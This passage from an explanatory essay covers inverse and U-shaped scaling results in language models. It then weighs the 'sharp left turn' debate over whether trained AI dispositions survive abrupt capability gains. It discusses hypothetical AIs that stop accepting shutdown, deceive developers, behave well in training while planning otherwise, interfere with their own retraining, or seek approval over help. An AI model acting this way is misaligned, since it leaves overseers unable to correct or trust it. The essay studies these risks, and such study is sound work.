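| davinci | 88% | 51% | 31% |
| davinci-v2 | 94% | 95% | 56% |
| davinci-v3 | 95% | 99% | 71% |

The order of events fits the account, since knowledge improved first and accuracy on negated questions fell until the models could recognize negation. The scores fit less well. For the last three models, the formula predicts 14, 85 and 93 per cent on negated questions, but they scored 31, 56 and 71. Zhang and colleagues say they want to explain the shape of the curve, not predict exact scores. However, the last two models are later versions of davinci with different training, so the recovery may be due more to training than to size.

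The experiment used only 100 questions, from a set that Zhang and colleagues had selected because larger models did better on the original versions. That selection makes a decline on the negated versions more likely, so the experiment doesn't show how often negation causes a decline.

The same models can score far below their ability, depending on the examples they are given. Solved examples without reasoning lowered davinci's accuracy on negated questions from 31 to 9 per cent, but examples with reasoning raised it to 89 per cent.

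### Separating hard questions from easy ones

Performance on part of a benchmark can follow a U-shaped curve even if the overall score never falls. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) examined the results of 56 models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on many subjects, which they sorted into ten groups by difficulty. As training computation increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly canceled out at first, which could explain why overall accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then improved suddenly.

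One hard question asks where heat "doesn't flow from", according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave the correct option an average probability of 18 per cent, and gave 29 per cent to the option that would be correct without "doesn't". This looks like the distractor in NeQA, but another wrong option also got 29 per cent, so overlooking the negation can't be the whole explanation.

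Wu and Lo's definition of difficulty may also have created part of the pattern. They scored each answer as −(1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct option. A model that guesses among four options scores −0.56, while one that is confidently wrong, with *p* at 0.05, scores −0.90. They called a question hard if the smaller models had low average scores on it. The smallest models mostly guess, so the hard group will contain questions that somewhat larger models get confidently wrong, and the easy group will contain those they get confidently right. Scores in the two groups would then move apart at first even if no question had a distractor. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the scores of another would be a fairer test.

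### What happens with newer models?

Most of these results come from models that are several years old. GPT-4, released in 2023, already did well on Hindsight Neglect, Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra. But McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models that reason before answering, including Claude Sonnet 4, on nine of the same tasks. It varied the amount of reasoning rather than the size of the model. With more reasoning, all the models improved on Resisting Correction, while their accuracy on NeQA and Into the Unknown stayed about the same. These trends don't show whether a larger model would do better or worse than a smaller one.

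No one appears to have published a comparison of the leading models of 2026 by size on all eleven tasks. This would be difficult because developers often don't disclose their models' sizes. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, excluded proprietary models for this reason. It found that smaller models still beat larger ones in a minority of comparisons. When the researchers retested 375 of these cases with step-by-step reasoning, the smaller model's median advantage fell from 8 to 0 on their measure, but the smaller model kept an advantage of at least 5 in 96 cases.

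Long answers may cause some of larger models' failures. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with at least 70 billion. Hakim then gave these problems to three small and four large models and asked for brief answers. The large models' accuracy rose from 40 to 67 per cent, while the small models' fell by 3 percentage points. The small models were still ahead overall, but the large ones overtook them in mathematics and in science and engineering.

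Hakim concludes that ordinary prompts hide what large models can do. This is plausible, but the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of brevity. Hakim selected the problems because large models had done badly on them, and the models always chose the most probable next word, so repeating a prompt would reproduce the same mistakes. Almost any new wording might turn some of those mistakes into correct answers. Rewording the prompt without limiting the length of answers would show how much of the improvement comes from brevity. Hakim also acknowledges that the chosen models had an unusually large gap to begin with. Two of the four "large" models were below the study's own threshold of 70 billion parameters, and the set consisted of older open models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

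Some declines may not be caused by distractors. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable models make worse forecasts by one measure, even among the most advanced models, and attributes the decline to overcommitment. By another measure, the same forecasts improve as models become more capable, so whether there is a decline can depend on the scoring rule.

### Can the same competition occur within one learner?

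McKenzie and colleagues also found declines within single training runs, and the amount of relevant training data seems to matter in both settings. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on film reviews followed by sentences such as "This does suggest it is good", a small share of which contained "not". They then tested the models on the negated sentences:

| Share of training sentences with "not" | Trend with model size after one epoch | Trend with model size after three epochs |
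|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Inverse | U-shaped |
| 0.1% | U-shaped | Improvement |
| 1% | Improvement | Not reported |

Rarer exceptions also produced a deeper drop in Sabatelli's wave task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training reduces error on the most common sentences first and on rare ones later. A larger model may get further through this process than a smaller one with the same data. If so, models of increasing size would resemble successive checkpoints of one model. That could explain why both curves are U-shaped, but researchers would still have to test a model's checkpoints to find out whether it had the right answer and lost it.

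In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) overlook this difference. They gave Pythia models the words "Smiles indicate" and compared the probabilities of "happiness" and "happy". The models with 410 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters favored "happiness", but the one with 6.9 billion favored "happy". The researchers call this U-shaped learning and suggest that the 6.9-billion-parameter model favored "happy" because "smiles" and "happy" often occur together on the web.

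This result comes from a single prompt, and the models with 70 and 160 million parameters got it wrong too, so the full sequence isn't a simple U. The dip at 6.9 billion may also be an accident of one training run. On a different prompt in the same study, three of five small GPT-2 models failed, although the five differed only in their random starting points. The distractor is a possible explanation, but Shirin Abkenar and colleagues didn't test it by changing how often the two words appear together in the training text.

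## How far do the child and animal cases apply to dispositions in artificial networks?

Soares's "sharp left turn" is the point at which an AI's abilities carry over to situations far outside its training but its trained dispositions don't. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he compares it to people building rockets even though natural selection never tested their ancestors on rocketry.

Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in video games. The AI learns to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It gives good answers to moral dilemmas. The company concludes that alignment is easy. After the turn, the AI's habits of accurate thinking still work, but it is no longer disposed to let people shut it down, and it deceives them if that is useful.

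He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, because the same simple logic underlies them all. Nothing comparable pulls a system's goals toward what its developers want. Shutdown would also stop a system from achieving almost any goal, so a system that reasons well has a motive to drop a trained habit of accepting it.

Soares bases this mainly on human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, and hunger and sexual desire served that end well among early humans. People can now reason about how to have as many descendants as possible, but they use contraception instead.

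People still desire food and sex, but acting on those desires no longer serves reproduction as well as it did. An AI might similarly keep a disposition through an abrupt change but act on it in ways its developers never wanted, or it might lose the disposition. The child and animal cases are mainly relevant to the risk of losing it.

### Replies to Soares

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the sudden leap in human capabilities had a cause that AI development lacks. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion small updates in a generation, while evolution makes one. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Even if people pass on only a ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers don't throw away learning on that scale, so Pope sees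 no similar source of sudden gains for AI systems.

He also denies that modern people are an example of a trained disposition failing in a new environment. People today learn from birth in the modern world, unlike an ancient hunter-gatherer who moved to a city. Children and moths are better precedents in this respect, because the same individual goes through the change.

Mowshowitz (2023) objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that if we ignored every precedent whose known mechanism doesn't directly apply to AI, we would have to discard most arguments of this kind. This is a fair objection to ignoring evolution completely, but Pope is right that the mechanism matters, including for reassuring precedents. If children return to "went" only because their parents keep saying it, that return is no evidence about an AI that is no longer being taught.

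Millidge (2024) argues the opposite of Soares's thesis in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*: judging outcomes is probably easy and therefore generalizes further than the ability to achieve them. Developers who train an AI with human feedback often use a reward model to score its answers, and this can be as simple as a small extra layer on top of the main model. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* illustrates the same idea with someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague but can still oppose making one. People could therefore give an AI preferences about things that nobody can do yet.

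A small layer is probably enough because the main model has already largely interpreted the answer. This makes preferences easy to add, but the layer depends on the main model continuing to represent things the same way.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes writes that he thinks the two sides disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI. He expects the sharp left turn to come when systems can generate ideas, judge for themselves which make sense, and keep building on the results. In 2025 he thought publicly available models could not yet do this to any significant degree, but warned that this judgment might soon be outdated.

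One reader replied that AI models learn about human values from far more detailed material than evolution provided, including court cases and millions of personal stories. The reader also expected progress to be gradual enough for developers to correct problems in each new generation. Byrnes answered that the turn hadn't happened yet, so observing current models couldn't settle how a system would behave after it. The reader accepted this for a sudden change, but expected a gradual one to give some warning.

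### The argument from precedent

No one appears to have argued explicitly from U-shaped learning or metamorphosis to the survival of an AI's dispositions, but some people have come close. A reader of Soares's essay asked whether raising a child would count as a real example of developing an intelligence. Ruthenis (2022), in *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn*, argued that human values survived the human leap, even though the pursuit of descendants didn't. Levin (2024), in *Self-Improvising Memory*, considers the problem of how a mind lasts through change relevant to engineering new kinds of minds. A full version of the argument might go like this:

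1. Learned behavior has survived a reorganization, or returned after one.
2. It did so because a trace survived or because teaching continued.
3. The same cause would operate in an artificial network.
4. The network's trained dispositions would therefore survive or return.

The precedents show at most that a disposition could survive, so they don't support the stronger conclusion. Learned behavior has sometimes survived or returned, but infant mice normally lose their fear of a chamber permanently, and the smaller Pythia models never regained the pronoun rule.

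The evidence that memory survives reorganization is also weakest in fruit flies, where researchers know most about the reorganization, because the latest experiments found no surviving shock memory. Nobody examined the brains of the moths that kept an aversion, and researchers only infer that a reorganization happens in children.

The cause differs between cases too. Continued teaching can explain the recovery of "went" but not the moths' aversion. Whether either cause would operate in an AI depends on four things:

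| Case | Does teaching continue? | Does the old structure remain? | Does the old cue still work? | What did the learner learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child who says "went" | Yes | Probably much of it | Yes | An exception to a rule |
| Moth that avoids an odor | No | Unknown | Yes, in a new body | One association |
| Mouse trained in infancy | No | Some of the neurons do | Not without help | One association |
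| AI after a sharp left turn | Depends on the developers | Depends on the kind of change | Disputed | Disputed |

### Does teaching continue?

Developers can keep training an AI on examples of the behavior they want, much as parents keep saying "went". If the abrupt change happens during training, developers may be able to notice the drop and correct it. This is the strongest reason for optimism, because several networks recovered lost behavior while they were still receiving the right examples.

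But parents have two advantages over developers. They know the correct past tense, and the child has no reason to hide an error from them. An AI's supervisors may reward a bad answer if they don't understand the new weapon or economic plan it has developed. Soares also expects a system to have reasons to deceive its developers after the turn, so it might give the right answers in training while planning to act differently elsewhere.

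Byrnes doubts that people will remain involved in every step. He accepts that supervision reduces the danger when people use AI as a tool, but he expects developers to build systems that make discoveries on their own. Teaching could then stop just when the system's options are changing fastest. Even continued teaching may not be enough, since Li and Sreedhar couldn't restore their small models' pronoun rule by adding examples.

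### Does the old structure remain?

Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent improvements in AI capabilities, and expects none of the improvements to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. Training with human feedback, for example, should still work after developers change how much data they use for a model of a given size. He expects some problems, but thinks ordinary engineering can solve them. He proposes testing this by choosing a technique and an improvement at random and measuring whether the improvement makes the technique less effective.

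This is encouraging for developers who want to train a good disposition into a new model, but it doesn't show that the disposition would survive in an old one. If they start again from random weights, none of the earlier structure remains and they have to teach the disposition again. Reteaching it may be enough for safety, provided they can do it before the new model causes harm. Pope is more worried about AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, because small changes could build up and move a system away from human values.

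More of the old structure probably remains when developers continue to train the same network. For example, in unlearning experiments, language models still contained much of the information that seemed to have been removed. But those experiments mostly tested factual knowledge and involved fairly limited further training, not the kind of abrupt change Soares describes.

A sharp left turn might not involve reorganizing the network. Byrnes points out that people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons in about 100,000 years with basically the same brains. They gained knowledge, which gave them new options. An AI that changed in the same way could keep its structure and dispositions, and the danger would come from how it acted on those dispositions. Metamorphosis would then be a poor precedent, regardless of the results of future moth experiments.

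### Does the old cue still mean the same thing?

Levin is more interested in how a caterpillar's memory could be useful to a butterfly than in where it survives. Suppose a caterpillar learns that a certain color means leaves are nearby, and crawls toward it. The butterfly has different eyes, controls its body differently and drinks nectar, so the original memory is useless to it. To benefit, it has to generalize the lesson from leaves to food and apply it with a new body. Levin calls this remapping. He argues that living things preserve what mattered about an experience, not its exact details. He considers puberty a milder example of such a change, since it alters people's preferences and priorities.

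The moth experiments support only a limited version of this idea. The moths were tested with the same odor and tube they had encountered as caterpillars, so they had to use what they had learned in a new body, but they didn't have to work out how it applied to a new way of life.

If Levin is right, a surviving trace isn't enough to preserve a useful disposition. After the change, the AI that learned to let certain characters remove it from a game might treat this as a lesson about accepting human control, following the rules of games, or pleasing whoever is testing it. All three fit its training, but only the first would make it let people shut it down in the real world. Natural selection can favor butterflies that apply old lessons in useful ways, but an AI has no similar pressure toward the interpretation its developers intended unless they keep checking and correcting it.

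Ruthenis is more optimistic about systems with real goals. He expects an AI to protect such a goal and work out how to apply it in new circumstances, which he calls "goal translation". He doesn't expect an AI to do this for shallow properties, such as naively trained truthfulness, and he thinks it is hard to give an AI a safe goal in the first place.

Commenters disputed Ruthenis's claim that human values had survived. One pointed out that people 500 years ago burned cats alive for entertainment and would have run the world very differently from people today. If we define human values as the things that lasted, such as love and laughter, then they survived by definition. Another commenter thought that people from the past would probably agree with modern people after enough reflection. Ruthenis later wrote that he held the claim less strongly.

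### Is the disposition a rule or an exception?

Soares describes trained safeguards as patches that conflict with a system's general incentives. On this view, accepting shutdown is like the past tense "went", an exception that a general pattern tends to override. Performance dropped most on rare exceptions in Sabatelli's wave task, so a safeguard with few supporting training examples might be especially vulnerable.

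The comparison with children looks better if the disposition is more like the -ed rule. Children keep that rule while they say "goed", and they can apply it to verbs they have never heard. Pope argues that training a model to act in a certain way mainly makes it act similarly in similar circumstances. Training good behavior in a wide range of situations might therefore make it a general habit instead of a collection of exceptions.

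*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* disputes this, arguing that training favors simple solutions, which helps intelligent behavior generalize more than it helps behavior that follows human values. The main obstacle is that an AI could understand perfectly well what its supervisors want without being disposed to do it.

Learning a general rule also helps only if it is the right rule, because a wrong rule could be just as durable. An AI might learn to help people or to win their approval. Both rules produce the same behavior as long as the AI's supervisors judge every answer correctly, but they conflict when a harmful answer looks good to the supervisors.

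### Would a temporary loss be acceptable?

Even if a disposition that disappears later returns, an AI could do a great deal of harm in the meantime, whereas a child who says "goed" for two months does none. Even a small drop in reliability might matter. Adam's error rate in his worst month was 6 per cent. An AI that received 1,000 dangerous requests a day and failed to refuse them at that rate would comply with 60 a day.

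The drop could also prevent the recovery, which depends on continued teaching. A child's errors don't stop other people from saying "went", but an AI that no longer accepts correction might interfere with its own retraining. This is less of a problem if the drop happens in a closely supervised training run and the system can't yet do much damage.

Behavior that returns may also have a different cause than it did originally, as "told" did in Westermann's network. This makes little difference for a past tense, but an AI might first accept shutdown because it defers to people, and later because it has learned that resistance leads to more retraining. Its behavior would look the same in ordinary tests, but it might resist shutdown once it expected to succeed.

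A new mechanism isn't necessarily worse than the old one. The Pythia models recovered on the two-name task with the help of a newly trained component. An AI could similarly replace a crude habit of obedience with a better understanding of why people need to be able to correct it. To find out whether it had, researchers would have to test the AI where the possible motives lead to different behavior, and make sure it couldn't do harm if it failed.
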